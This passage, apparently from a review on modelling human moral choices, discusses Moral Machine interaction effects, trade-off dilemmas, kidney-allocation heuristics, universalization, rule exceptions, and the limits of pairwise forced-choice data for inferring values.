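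Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a term that favours the human side whenever a dilemma sets humans against animals. They found similar errors in dilemmas that set old against young, so they added terms for all six contrasts that the website's designers had built into the dilemmas. These terms are complicated interactions, because whether a dilemma is "humans against animals" depends on every character on both sides. In later rounds, they added finer contrasts, such as doctors against other people, and then combined the contrasts with the crossing signal and the direction of the car.

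The table shows the results on the held-out dilemmas. The last column is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a random case where a person picked a given side above a random case where a person did not. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Model | Held-out accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | 63.0% | 0.631 |
| Utilitarian | 71.9% | 0.779 |
| Hybrid | 75.6% | 0.814 |
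| Hybrid with six contrasts | 76.0% | 0.823 |
| With finer contrasts | 76.4% | 0.825 |
| With two-way combinations | 76.4% | 0.829 |
| With three-way combinations | 76.8% | 0.830 |
| Neural network | 76.8% | 0.833 |

The revisions closed most of the gap in AUC and the whole gap in accuracy, which was only 1.2 points. Tossing a coin would give 50% accuracy, so the additive hybrid model was already 25.6 points above chance, compared with the network's 26.8. No model with one set of weights for everyone could do much better, because people disagree. Predicting the majority's answer in every dilemma would be right 80.4% of the time, and that figure is inflated because the researchers calculated it on the same answers that determined the majority.

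On this evidence, additivity is a good approximation on average but a bad one in particular kinds of dilemma. An error of 40 percentage points on dilemmas about jaywalkers and animals hardly affects overall accuracy if those dilemmas are a small part of the collection.

The final model has 211 weights, far fewer than the network, and Agrawal and colleagues call it entirely interpretable. Every term has a name, but the weights are harder to interpret than before because how much a character matters now depends on the rest of the dilemma. A man has a utility of 0.339, a dog 0.333 and a homeless person 0.208. A separate weight of 1.034 favours humans when they face animals, and further terms adjust it for the signal and the car's direction. The utilities alone therefore don't show that people valued dogs about as much as men and more than homeless people.

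An automatic search for interactions was less successful. Agrawal and colleagues started with the hybrid model's features and their two-way and three-way interactions, then used a statistical procedure to repeatedly discard those without a clear effect. The resulting model had 181 features and an accuracy of 75.8%, slightly below the hybrid model with six contrasts. The contrasts that mattered involved whole groups of characters, which no combination of two or three characters could represent.

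### Three effects and three new experiments

People who search a large dataset for patterns will find some that are accidental. Agrawal and colleagues therefore picked three of the effects they had found, registered their predictions in advance, and tested them on about 2,000 new participants recruited online.

They call one effect criminal dehumanization, meaning that being human counts for less against an animal if the human is a criminal. The term favouring humans over animals improved the model overall but made it worse when the human was a criminal, so they had to cancel it for criminals. In the new experiment, participants chose between a dog and a human. When the car was heading for a human who was crossing legally, 89% saved an ordinary man and 65% saved a criminal. Participants saved criminals less often than ordinary men, old men and homeless people in all 18 comparisons, by 9 to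 24 percentage points.

This confirms that people are less willing to save a man over a dog when the man is a criminal, but it is not good evidence of an interaction. An additive model could produce the same two percentages by giving criminals a utility about 1.5 lower than other men. That model would also predict that people save the man over the criminal 81% of the time when nothing else differs, but the experiment did not include that choice. The evidence for an interaction comes from the Moral Machine data, where a low utility for criminals was not enough to explain people's choices.

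The "age of responsibility" effect is a clearer challenge to additivity. In one set of Moral Machine dilemmas, the car is heading for a girl, and an old woman is on the other side. When the girl was crossing illegally, 66% of people saved her, but only 53% saved her side when an adult woman was added to each side. The added women cancel out in the hybrid model, so it predicts that the two figures will be equal. When the girl was crossing legally, adding the women made little difference (89% without them and 87% with them).

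Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children for crossing illegally because children may not know that it is wrong, whereas an adult in the group should know better. A simpler explanation would be that the extra woman on the girl's side lowers its utility by being one more jaywalker, as she would in a model like Kim and colleagues', which counts the people crossing on red. But then, when the girl's side is crossing legally and the old woman's side illegally, an extra jaywalker should hurt the old woman's side and help the girl's, and it did not. The presence of an adult seems to matter only when the other offender is a child.

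The new experiment supports this effect less securely. Three of the four differences the researchers predicted were statistically significant, and seven of the eight comparisons where they predicted no difference showed none. They say the differences went in the expected direction, but their supplementary table shows the reverse. For example, it lists 81% of participants as saving a girl's side when it included an adult and 73% when it did not. Swapped column headings would explain this, and readers could check using the data the researchers put online.

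The remaining effect is that people interpret a missing crossing signal differently depending on who is in the car's path. If a woman is in the car's path and a man is on the other side, people treat a missing signal as halfway between crossing legally and crossing illegally. In the new experiment, 55% saved her when there was no signal, close to the average of 50% for the legal and illegal versions. If the man is in the car's path instead, people treat him almost as if he were crossing illegally. Only 14% saved him, compared with an average of 25% for the other two versions. The same happened with large people and athletes, and all eight predictions held. Agrawal and colleagues call this an asymmetric notion of responsibility, in which people give the benefit of the doubt to those they already want to save.

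The logistic curve explains part of this asymmetry. The curve bends upwards at low probabilities, so the midpoint between two utilities gives a probability below the average of the two probabilities. If the signal moves the difference in utility by 1 in either direction, an average of 25% corresponds to about 21% at the midpoint, which still leaves a gap between 21% and 14%. The gap is wider in the original Moral Machine data, where 19% saved the man when there was no signal, while the same calculation gives about 36%.

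### Outside the closed world

Agrawal and colleagues had two advantages that researchers studying everyday dilemmas lack. The Moral Machine has twenty types of character, three states of the crossing signal and two possible positions for the car, so 42 numbers describe any of its dilemmas completely. They also had enough answers for a network to learn what the additive model missed. Using simulated participants, Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, likewise found that neural networks predicted better than a hierarchical choice model when that model's formula was wrong.

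The gain in accuracy was small, but it may differ for other dilemmas. Philosophers pick examples in which considerations affect each other strongly, so these examples do not show how common such effects are. The Moral Machine has the opposite bias. Its characters have made no promises, given no consent and received no threats, and such facts are the most likely to cancel or reverse a reason. A model could do well on the website's dilemmas without being tested on a case like the stolen book.

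Dimensions learned from text might account for some interactions before the weighted scores are added up. In weights to words, the language model scores an action's moral integrity from a description of the whole action. If the description mentions that the lender stole the book, the language model may give "returns the book to the lender" a low score, and the usual positive weight on integrity would then give the right prediction. Part of the moral reasoning would have moved from the participant's weights into the language model's scores, which the participant cannot correct. A researcher could test for this by adding one fact at a time to a dilemma, such as the theft, and checking whether it changes the scores, people's choices or both.

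## Do people weigh considerations, or follow rules and shortcuts?

Adding interaction terms makes a choice model more flexible, but the model still weighs considerations. People may decide differently, for example by always obeying one rule or by counting the points in favour of each option. A model that uses weights can still fit their choices, so a good fit doesn't show how they decided.

### A dilemma with a middle way

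The best evidence that people weigh moral considerations comes from an experiment that let them compromise. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, asked 1,745 American adults to imagine a war that country A is certain to win against country B. If A uses only conventional weapons, millions of conscripted soldiers will die, about half on each side. If A bombs B's civilians, who opposed the war, B will surrender sooner and fewer soldiers will die. A can also combine some bombing with some fighting. Participants chose the solution they felt was morally right.

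Participants answered 21 versions of the dilemma with different numbers, 15 of which offered a compromise between the two extremes. They then answered all 21 again with the same numbers but a different background. For some participants, the civilians had supported the war, and for others, the soldiers had volunteered. The order of the rounds varied because the second round was partly meant to test whether such facts mattered. 71% of participants chose a compromise in at least one round. Few of these choices look like mistakes, because 85% of those who compromised in each round did so at least three times.

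Compromises are a problem for the psychologist Joshua Greene's influential theory that an emotional alarm forbids harming an innocent person, while slower reasoning favours saving the most lives. Fiery Cushman and Greene suggested that neither demand is negotiable. If so, people might switch between the two extremes but would not compromise. Guzmán and colleagues conclude instead that people have a "moral trade-off system", which rates how right each available solution is and selects the highest-rated one.

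Compromises are also a problem for the simplest kind of weighing. Suppose someone counts one civilian as worth 1.5 soldiers and adds up the lives. If each civilian's death saves two soldiers, this person should sacrifice every civilian on offer, and if it saves only 1.2 soldiers, none. A middle option never scores highest. Guzmán and colleagues therefore fitted a curved function to the average answers. With one parameter rounded to 2, it becomes:

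rightness = √(w × c) + √((1 − w) × s)

In this formula, c is the number of civilians spared, s is the number of soldiers saved, and w is the weight on civilians. The square roots mean that each further life saved in a group adds less than the one before, so the best choice can be to save some people from each group. The estimated w was 0.61 when neither group had wanted the war, 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered, and 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war. With a w of 0.61, the formula implies saving about 56% of the soldiers when each civilian's death saves two, and 69% when it saves 3.5.

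### Testing for consistency

If people choose by weighing considerations, their choices should not contradict one another. Guzmán and colleagues checked this with the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preferences, a test from economics. Choosing an option reveals that a person ranks it at least as high as every other available option. The researchers linked these rankings into chains and checked them for contradictions. The table shows how many million lives each option saves in two versions of the dilemma.

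| | Sacrifice no civilians | Sacrifice 1 million | Sacrifice 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1: 4 million soldiers at risk | 2 civilians, 0 soldiers | 1 civilian, 2 soldiers | 0 civilians, 4 soldiers |
| Version 2: 7 million soldiers at risk | 2 civilians, 0 soldiers | 1 civilian, 3 soldiers | 0 civilians, 7 soldiers |

Suppose someone sacrifices one million civilians in version 1 but none in version 2. The first choice ranks "1 civilian, 2 soldiers" at least as high as "2 civilians, 0 soldiers". The second ranks "2 civilians, 0 soldiers" at least as high as "1 civilian, 3 soldiers", which is clearly better than "1 civilian, 2 soldiers". The two choices contradict each other because the person accepted one trade-off and refused a better one.

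Over 21 versions, a participant could commit up to 152 such violations, and random answers produce a median of 61. In the round where neither group had wanted the war, 71% of participants committed none. The compromises were clearly not noise, since 59% of compromisers committed no violations and 92% committed seven or fewer. By comparison, Guzmán and colleagues simulated people who were perfectly consistent except for one random slip, and only 39% of them had no violations.

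A person can pass the test without using a scoring function, because passing shows only that some such function could have produced their choices. Guzmán and colleagues acknowledge that someone who always picks the same extreme will pass. The rule "always sacrifice half the civilians" produces consistent compromises, although the researchers argue that no inflexible rule can. Apart from the effects of rounding, anyone who follows this rule will pass, because the number of civilians spared multiplied by the number of soldiers saved is largest at the halfway point. In the table, this product is 2 and 3 for the halfway options and 0 for all the extremes. Following the rule also doesn't require keeping track of any comparisons, although they argue that conscious reasoning could not produce the results because a person would have to keep track of up to 435.

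Halving can't explain all the choices, because it would save the same share of the soldiers in every version. Participants on average saved a larger share when each civilian's death saved more soldiers. But that average could combine people who always halve with people who switch from one extreme to the other when each death saves enough soldiers. To rule this out, one would need to check whether each person who compromised changed their compromise when the numbers changed.

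### Protecting the person who suffers most

A moral principle can also be one of the things that people weigh. In *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences* (Zoh, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 68 people repeatedly decided whether one person or a group of three or four should undergo a painful cold-water test. The task was incentivised, so more was at stake than in a hypothetical trolley problem.

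For example, suppose the choice is between 60 seconds for one person and 30 seconds for each of four people. The utilitarian choice is to pick the one person, because the total is then 60 seconds instead of 120. If the participant picks the group, nobody suffers for more than 30 seconds. Zoh and colleagues call this the Rawlsian choice, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society gives priority to its worst-off members. In two thirds of the trials, one of the outcomes would happen unless the participant pressed a button. Someone who thinks it wrong to choose a victim could decline to press it, which the researchers call the Kantian strategy.

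Participants made the Rawlsian choice 59% of the time. They favoured the default only when it was also the Rawlsian option. This is a weak test of Kant's ethics, because not pressing a button might reflect only a reluctance to act, which the CNI model separates from respect for norms.

The model that fitted best weighs the two remaining principles against each other. In simplified form, the advantage of picking the group in the example is

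a × (60 − 30) − (1 − a) × (120 − 60)

where a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the person who suffers most. The result is positive if a is above two thirds. The full model adds a personal threshold for how much harm it is acceptable to impose on one person.

This model predicted choices much better than versions that fixed a at 0 or at 1 for everybody. Most participants must have mixed the two principles, because people's rates of Rawlsian choice had a standard deviation of only 20 percentage points. The model's better predictions alone would not show this, since they could also occur if some people always followed one principle and the rest always followed the other. Participants also chose the group more often as the harm to the one person grew. They gave the worst-off priority only up to a point, not the strict priority that Rawls gave them.

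### Twenty people and a kidney

Both experiments asked people to trade off two quantities, which makes weighing fairly easy. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about a choice with more factors: who should receive a donated kidney. Participants first said which facts about a patient should matter, then explained their choices in three comparisons between two patients. The descriptions covered six features: the years of life a patient would gain, dependents, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and serious crimes.

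Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or otherwise treated a feature as more than a simple quantity. Some cared only whether a patient had any dependents, not how many. One compared one child losing a parent with two children losing a parent and said "the suffering is enormous in both situations". Others ignored time on the waiting list until it reached five years, after the interviewers told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average.

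Participants also took shortcuts when comparing patients. Several ignored any feature on which the two were close. One person dismissed a two-year difference in waiting time and decided on the five extra years of life. Some let a single feature settle a hard case. One of them felt that the pros and cons cancelled out and gave the kidney to whoever had waited longer. Others gave each patient a point for every feature in that patient's favour, and one participant reached a score of three to two this way.

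But the interviews also contain evidence of weighing. When shown descriptions of five strategies, many participants said that giving each feature a weight was closest to what they did, though they could say only which features mattered more and couldn't give numbers. The person who counted three points to two added that dependents and years of life carried more weight. The weights could also depend on the comparison, as for one participant who gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar.

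Four people changed their opinions as they talked, for example about whether dependents should matter. Six expressed uncertainty, and some said more information about the patients might change their decision. A model that assumes fixed weights treats these changes and doubts as noise.

Twenty interviews can show that these strategies exist, but not how common they are. Two of the three comparisons may also have encouraged shortcuts, because the researchers picked them from an earlier study in which many people found them difficult and changed their answers. And some participants confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend.

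People can use shortcuts without being careless. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) argue in *Bounded Morality* that anyone with limited time and attention has to choose between considering more people and thinking harder about each, and that simple rules are a sensible way to cope. But shortcuts can lead to contradictions. Suppose someone compares these three patients by counting the features in each one's favour.

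| Patient | Years of life gained | Years waiting | Dependents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 6 | 1 |

A beats B on years gained and waiting time. B beats C on years gained and dependents. C beats A on waiting time and dependents. The person therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of utilities can reproduce this cycle.

This problem could not have appeared in the war dilemma, which involves only two quantities. More of one always means less of the other, so counting would always end in a tie. People who were consistent about the war might be much less consistent about kidneys.

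### How the wrong model can predict well

Suppose a member of a hospital committee gives kidneys to patients with dependents ahead of patients without, regardless of how many dependents they have. If both patients have dependents, or neither does, the kidney goes to the one who would gain more years of life. If they are still tied, the committee member tosses a coin. Patients have between zero and three dependents and would gain either 10 or 20 years, which makes eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs. The rule settles 22 of these pairs, and the other six are decided by coin toss.

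A fitted linear model adds 0.7 to a patient's utility for each dependent and 0.1 for each year of life. It makes the same choice as the committee member in 20 of the 22 pairs (91%), and no other weights would do better. The table shows five of the 28 pairs.

| First patient | Second patient | Committee member picks | Difference in utility | Model picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dependents, 10 years | 0 dependents, 20 years | First | 0.4 | First |
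| 2 dependents, 10 years | 1 dependent, 20 years | Second | −0.3 | Second |
| 1 dependent, 10 years | 0 dependents, 20 years | First | −0.3 | Second |
| 3 dependents, 10 years | 1 dependent, 20 years | Second | 0.4 | First |
| 3 dependents, 10 years | 1 dependent, 10 years | Coin toss | 1.4 | First |

The committee member gives no weight to a second or third dependent, but the model's weights imply that every dependent matters as much as seven years of a patient's life. In the last pair, the model gives the first patient an 80% chance of being chosen, while the true figure is 50%. A hospital that turned these weights into a policy would favour large families, which the committee member did not want.

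### Editing the features before adding them up

One remedy is to let the computer learn how a person treats each feature. The model in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) transforms each feature with an editing rule and then combines the results. For the committee member, the rule for dependents would turn 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 0, 1, 1 and 1. Other rules might ignore a feature or make each extra year count for less than the last.

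Cousins and colleagues derive this structure from a few assumptions, or axioms:

1. The order in which the two options appear makes no difference.
2. The probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C determine the probability of choosing A over C.
3. Whatever the option and whatever the probability, some other option exists against which a person would choose it with that probability. (This is a technical condition.)
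4. The effect of changing two features together follows from the effects of changing each one separately.

The first three imply that every option has a single score and that differences between scores determine the probabilities, as in the Bradley–Terry model, although the S-shaped curve need not be the logistic one. With the logistic curve, for example, if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. The fourth axiom implies that the score is a sum of separately edited features:

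score = h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + …

where x₁ is the value of the first feature and h₁ is its editing rule. If every editing rule is a straight line, this is the ordinary linear model. A weaker form of the fourth axiom lets one feature change how the model edits another, so it permits some interactions.

The researchers tested the model on kidney choices from two earlier studies, with 15 and 40 participants. They also simulated five decision-makers who used shortcuts from the interviews. They fitted each model to 70% of a person's choices and used it to predict the rest. The table compares the average accuracy of several models.

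| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited features | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Linear (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Drift diffusion | 89% | 88% | not tested |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For real people, editing the features improved on the linear model's accuracy by at most one percentage point. Few participants may have used thresholds, or accuracy may be a poor way to detect them. For example, one simulated decision-maker gives a point to the patient who would gain more years, a point to any patient with dependents and a point to any patient who has waited more than six years, then adds random noise. The linear model predicted 74% of its choices and the model with edited features predicted 76%, even though only the model with edited features revealed the jumps at one dependent and at six years.

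The same method suggested that one real participant cared about years of life only when a patient had no dependents, and that the first dependent mattered much more than the second. Its predictions were again only slightly better than the linear model's (78% against 76%). This finding remains a hypothesis because the researchers don't know the participant's true rule, as they did for the simulated person. They could test it by asking the participant or by writing new comparisons.

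The axioms also exclude some of the shortcuts from the interviews. Suppose three otherwise identical patients have waited one, three and five years, and someone ignores gaps of two years but not gaps of four. This person has no preference between the first and second patients or between the second and third, so the second axiom requires even odds between the first and third. But the person clearly favours the third. Although the model can edit a patient's waiting time, it cannot ignore a difference between patients just because the difference is small. It also cannot fully reproduce counting, because counting can lead to circular preferences.

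Smeele and colleagues reviewed 277 studies and found only one health study that replaced the standard weighted sum with a decision rule designed for people who regard some trade-offs as taboo. They say standard models fit moral decisions poorly because people follow norms about what is right and what others approve of, sometimes judge by emotion or intuition, and use shortcuts such as accepting the default or imitating their peers.

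Smeele and colleagues add that the theory behind these models assumes self-interest, but this overstates the point, because a utility can include concern for anyone. Their worry about policy is more serious, as the example of the large families shows. They suggest combining choice models with machine learning, which often predicts choices better, but better predictions alone would not rule out that kind of mistake.

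### "What if everyone did that?"

Editing rules still start from a list of features, but some moral reasoning depends on things that have not happened and will not. For example, many people think it is wrong not to vote, even though one vote almost never changes the result. They may explain this by asking what would happen if everybody stayed at home.

Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, tested whether people judge this way. In their main story, 20 holidaymakers fish in a lake, and a new hook would let each of them catch far more. It does no harm if fewer than three people use it, but if more than seven do, the fish will die out by the end of the summer. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will. In one version, the others aren't interested in it, while in the other, all 19 would like to use it but hold back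 to protect the fish. John's hook does no harm in either version, yet 76% of participants found it acceptable for him to use it in the first and only 44% in the second.

Another experiment held constant any social norm that participants might have inferred from the neighbours' restraint. In both versions, the neighbours held back because they were committed to traditional fishing. When too many hooks would wipe out the fish, 51% of participants found John's plan acceptable. When no number of hooks could harm the fish, 93% did. The norm therefore can't explain the difference.

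Levine and colleagues express the idea as a formula:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β))

U(0) is everyone's total welfare if nobody uses the hook, and U(n) is the total if everyone who wants to use it does. The number τ measures how much this comparison matters, and β is a general leaning towards approval or disapproval. The comparison counts only people who want to act. Otherwise it would imply that becoming a dentist is wrong, because society would collapse if everyone became one, even though few people would do so if everyone felt free to.

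This is the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley–Terry model, but it compares two imaginary worlds. A model that describes only the actual results of John's action must give the same prediction whether or not the neighbours want the hook. Adding the number of interested neighbours as a feature is not enough, because that number matters only if the lake cannot support so many hooks, so someone has to work out what would happen before weighing the considerations.

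A rival explanation is that John takes advantage of other people's restraint. When Levine and colleagues asked participants which explanations of why the act was wrong were convincing, 86% accepted "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad", but 56% accepted that it was unfair. To separate the two, a researcher could write a story in which universal use would be disastrous but John gains nothing from the others' restraint. The researchers came close with a version in which John runs a tour boat and wants to use an oil that would kill the fish if everybody used it. John doesn't need the fish, yet approval still fell from 71% to 42% when the fishermen also wanted the oil. However, John still enjoys a freedom that the others give up.

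Even in stories designed to prompt this reasoning, most people did not seem to use it. In a further experiment, the researchers varied both the number of interested neighbours and the number of hooks the lake could support. 55% of participants approved of John's plan every time, and 18% disapproved every time. The remaining 27% changed their answers, mostly at the point where harm would begin if every interested neighbour used the hook. A single curve fitted to all participants would not describe any of these groups well.

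### When a rule may be broken

People who follow rules also make exceptions to them. For example, most people would let someone who has dropped a spoon ask for another without queuing again. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, wrote 25 such cases, set in a deli, an airport and a queue for a bathroom, and analysed the answers of 301 people. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) reports figures for a larger set of cases. Among 86 people, 88% would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar go first, but only 5% would let an airline passenger whose flight leaves in three hours do so.

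Awad and colleagues tried to explain the answers with a slightly more complicated rule, that people may skip the queue unless they want the main thing the queue is for. The rule failed because the share of people who approved varied gradually from case to case. If everyone followed the same rule, nearly everyone or nearly no one should approve in each case. They take the gradual pattern as evidence of more sophisticated thinking, but it could also arise if each person follows a simple rule and the rules differ. For example, some people might make exceptions only for emergencies, while others also make them for quick requests.

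Participants also rated how each case would affect the person skipping the queue, the people waiting, and everyone at the deli if anybody in the same situation could skip. The last rating correlated most strongly with their verdicts. However, the verdicts may have influenced the ratings, since someone who already thinks that skipping is fine may rate its consequences more favourably. Kwon, Tan and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *When it is not out of line to get out of line* by showing people a virtual queue for water and calculating what would happen if everyone in it headed straight for the water. These calculated outcomes, along with the actual benefits and harms, helped to explain people's judgements of those who left the queue.

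Asking what would happen if everyone felt free to act is one way of asking what people could agree to. In *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, Le Pargneux (2025) reviews evidence for this and for a related process called virtual bargaining, in which a person imagines what everyone affected would agree to if they could negotiate. On one theory Le Pargneux discusses, people use rules because they don't have time to negotiate every encounter, and rules usually give the same result as an agreement would. This would explain why people follow rules but also make exceptions, such as letting the diabetic go first in the deli, which the people there would presumably agree to.

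Agreement can matter even when the total benefit stays the same. Jin and colleagues describe a stranger who offers someone a million dollars to paint a neighbour's mailbox blue without asking the neighbour. Many people would accept this, especially if the neighbour received a good part of the money. Sharing the money does not increase the total, but it makes it more likely that the neighbour would have agreed. In another case, a stranger threatened to kill a man's son unless the man painted over a mural by his neighbour's daughter, and 87% of participants thought it was acceptable for him to do it. Weighing the son's life against the mural gives the same answer without considering agreement.

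The purpose of a rule matters too. Jin and colleagues invented a summer camp that bans jumping into the pool with a splash, and varied the reason for the ban. In one case, the camp wanted to protect artworks from the water, and a small girl's jumps were quiet but still made a big splash. Only 32% of participants would let her jump. The same jump would not have defeated the purpose of a ban meant to keep the noise down. A modeller could add a feature for whether an action defeats a rule's purpose, but scoring it would require knowing that purpose.

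## What is lost when people must pick one of two options?

Most of the studies so far made people pick one of two options, though the war dilemma also offered compromises. In other dilemmas, people might want to answer that both groups should count equally, or that they can't decide. If a survey doesn't offer these answers, the modeller has to infer people's views from the answers they gave instead.

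### Would people rather treat everyone equally?

Bigman and Gray suspected that Moral Machine visitors favoured women, the young and the rich only because every dilemma made them favour somebody. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain eight questions about how to program self-driving cars. One group chose between two policies, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The other group could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally.

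In the first group, 87.7% chose to save women. In the second, 97.9% chose equal treatment. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except one of the eight, which asked whether to save more people or fewer. About 80% chose to treat children and elderly people equally.

Both figures for gender could describe the same people. Someone who thinks gender should not matter may pick women for a very slight reason when forced to choose, and if nearly everyone shares that reason, nearly everyone gives the same answer. A Bradley–Terry model with one set of weights for everybody would still turn 87.7% into a utility difference of about 2, as large as the difference that four lives make to the mountain rescuer.

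The Moral Machine team's *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) objects that the first two policies mention killing and the third does not, though the third could just as accurately be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had partly tested this with 843 Americans by rewording the third policy so that the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But the new wording lowered support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, and 53.1% preferred to spare people who obey the law.

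Awad and colleagues also argued that visitors could have ignored age. Every dilemma involved at least two factors, so a visitor could have based the decision on another, such as whether the car had to swerve. If millions had done this, the effect of age would have been close to zero. However, nobody suggested this strategy to the visitors, and they would have had to follow it even when they slightly preferred to save the young.

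Their best evidence comes from an optional page after the 13 dilemmas. It had a slider for each of the nine factors, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among 585,531 visitors, the most common position was the midpoint for gender, fitness, pedestrians against passengers, and swerving, but not for favouring humans over pets, larger groups, the young or people crossing legally. The sliders conflicted most clearly with the dilemmas on social status, where visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but set the slider to equality. The sliders were also biased, because they started near positions estimated from each visitor's earlier choices.

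In both teams' data, most people want cars to ignore gender, fitness and status, although forced choices suggest otherwise. The teams' results on age conflict, and their methods differ too much to say which is right.

"Treat men and women equally" is also a different kind of answer from "save the women". It is a requirement for how the car behaves over many accidents, since in any single accident the car will still hit one group or the other.

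### Priorities about a whole rule

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) studies such demands mathematically. It considers a person with several priorities, each with its own weight. Each priority gives a score to a whole decision rule, which settles every case that might come up, but the researcher asks about only one case at a time.

For example, suppose that 100 accidents each endanger one member of group A and one member of group B, and that someone wants the rule to spare the two groups equally often. If the rule spares A in k cases, this priority could give the rule a score of −(k − 50)². The best choice in any one case then depends on the other 99. If m of those spare A, the advantage of sparing A in this case too is

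(m − 50)² − (m − 49)² = 99 − 2m

If m is 49, the advantage is 1, so the person should spare A, and if m is 50, it is −1, so they should spare B. But a person asked about one accident isn't told about the other 99. Across all the ways of deciding those 99, the advantages of sparing A and of sparing B cancel out exactly, so the person has no reason to favour either group in any single case, however much they care about the total.

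Now suppose the person also slightly prefers A, perhaps because their family belongs to it. Only this preference can affect their answers, so they pick A a little more often and the model gives A a higher utility. A rule that always picks the option with the higher utility then spares A all 100 times.

In an example from Flanigan and Si, a rule assigns two equally useful goods, one at a time, to a relative or a stranger. A person puts 90% of their weight on equality and 10% on family. By that person's own standards, giving one good to each scores 0.95, giving both to the relative scores 0.10, and giving both to the stranger scores 0. The rule inferred from the person's answers gives both to the relative.

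Flanigan and Si prove that when the reasons balance in this way, no method can recover the priority's weight from comparisons within single cases, even with unlimited answers or the knowledge that the person might care about equality. The model without the priority predicts the person's answers just as well, so held-out accuracy would not reveal the problem, and the loss matters only when someone turns the model into a rule.

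The proof assumes that a person answering one question gives equal weight to every way the other cases could be decided, but real people may not. Someone who believes that strangers usually lose out could pick the stranger to make the outcomes more equal. Their concern for equality would then affect the data, but a standard model would wrongly represent it as a preference for strangers.

Misreading can also happen without any such belief. Suppose the person wants A spared 55 times out of 100. The advantage of sparing A is then 109 − 2m, which averages 10 over all the ways of deciding the other cases. The person therefore leans towards A every time, and the fitted rule spares A 100 times instead of 55. Flanigan and Si prove a version of this with two cases.

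Their examples use rules that involve no chance. A rule that copied the model's probabilities would do better here, since a 52% probability of sparing A would mean sparing A in about 52 cases out of 100. But it would also choose randomly when the person wants a consistent answer, and would sometimes save one person instead of five.

Other priorities also depend on the pattern of decisions. Two examples are that nobody should receive too little in the long run, and that cases differing only in a patient's ethnicity should have the same outcome. The ten dimensions in weights to words could not represent either priority, because each dimension scores a single action.

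### When the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right

Flanigan and Si also prove that, within their framework, the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right if two conditions hold and the random part of people's answers follows the logistic curve.

- How strongly each priority favours one option over the other in a case never depends on how the rule decides other cases. Saving as many lives as possible meets this condition, but sparing two groups equally often does not.
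- The person is never too conflicted or too indifferent to choose. However close the reasons are, the person leans towards the stronger side, apart from random variation.

Neither condition requires an option's utility to be a sum of separate contributions from its features. The utility can include any interaction between the option's own features, so the problems of additive models are a separate issue.

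### Conflict and indifference

Flanigan and Si describe people who break the second condition by adding up the weighted reasons for each option separately. If the two sums together fall below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If they reach it but differ by only a small fraction of their total, the person is in conflict. The table applies this to three choices about whom or what a trolley should spare. The sums are invented, the threshold is 0.25, and a decision requires a difference of at least a quarter of the total.

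| Choice | Reasons for the first | Reasons for the second | Total | Difference | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your mother or 1,000 strangers | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.05 | Conflict |
| An old sandwich or a plastic bag | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Indifference |
| Five strangers or one | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Decided |

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference, so it treats the first two choices alike. At the level of noise in Flanigan and Si's simulations, it gives the first option a 62% chance in both. If people's forced answers vary, both choices simply look noisy. But someone who is indifferent will accept either outcome, whereas someone in conflict may regard either as a serious loss. (Whether such conflicts arise because some values cannot be compared at all is a further question.)

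Interviews suggest that conflict is common. In Keswani and colleagues' study of kidney allocation, one participant compared a patient who had a dependent with a patient who would live longer, and said "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Flanigan and Si searched the 20 transcripts for signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or expressing discomfort, and 18 of them contained at least one. The true rate is probably lower for ordinary questions, because phrases like "I think maybe" counted as signs and two of the three comparisons were unusually hard.

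### What people do when they can flip a coin

Two larger experiments on kidney allocation let some people avoid choosing between patients. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) first gave 122 Americans the same 15 pairs of patients, described by age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Sixty had to pick a patient, while the other 62 could also choose to flip a coin.

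People who could choose a coin flip did so in 30% of their answers. For one pair of patients, 90% of people without that option picked the same patient. Among people with the option, 35% picked that patient and 56% chose the coin flip.

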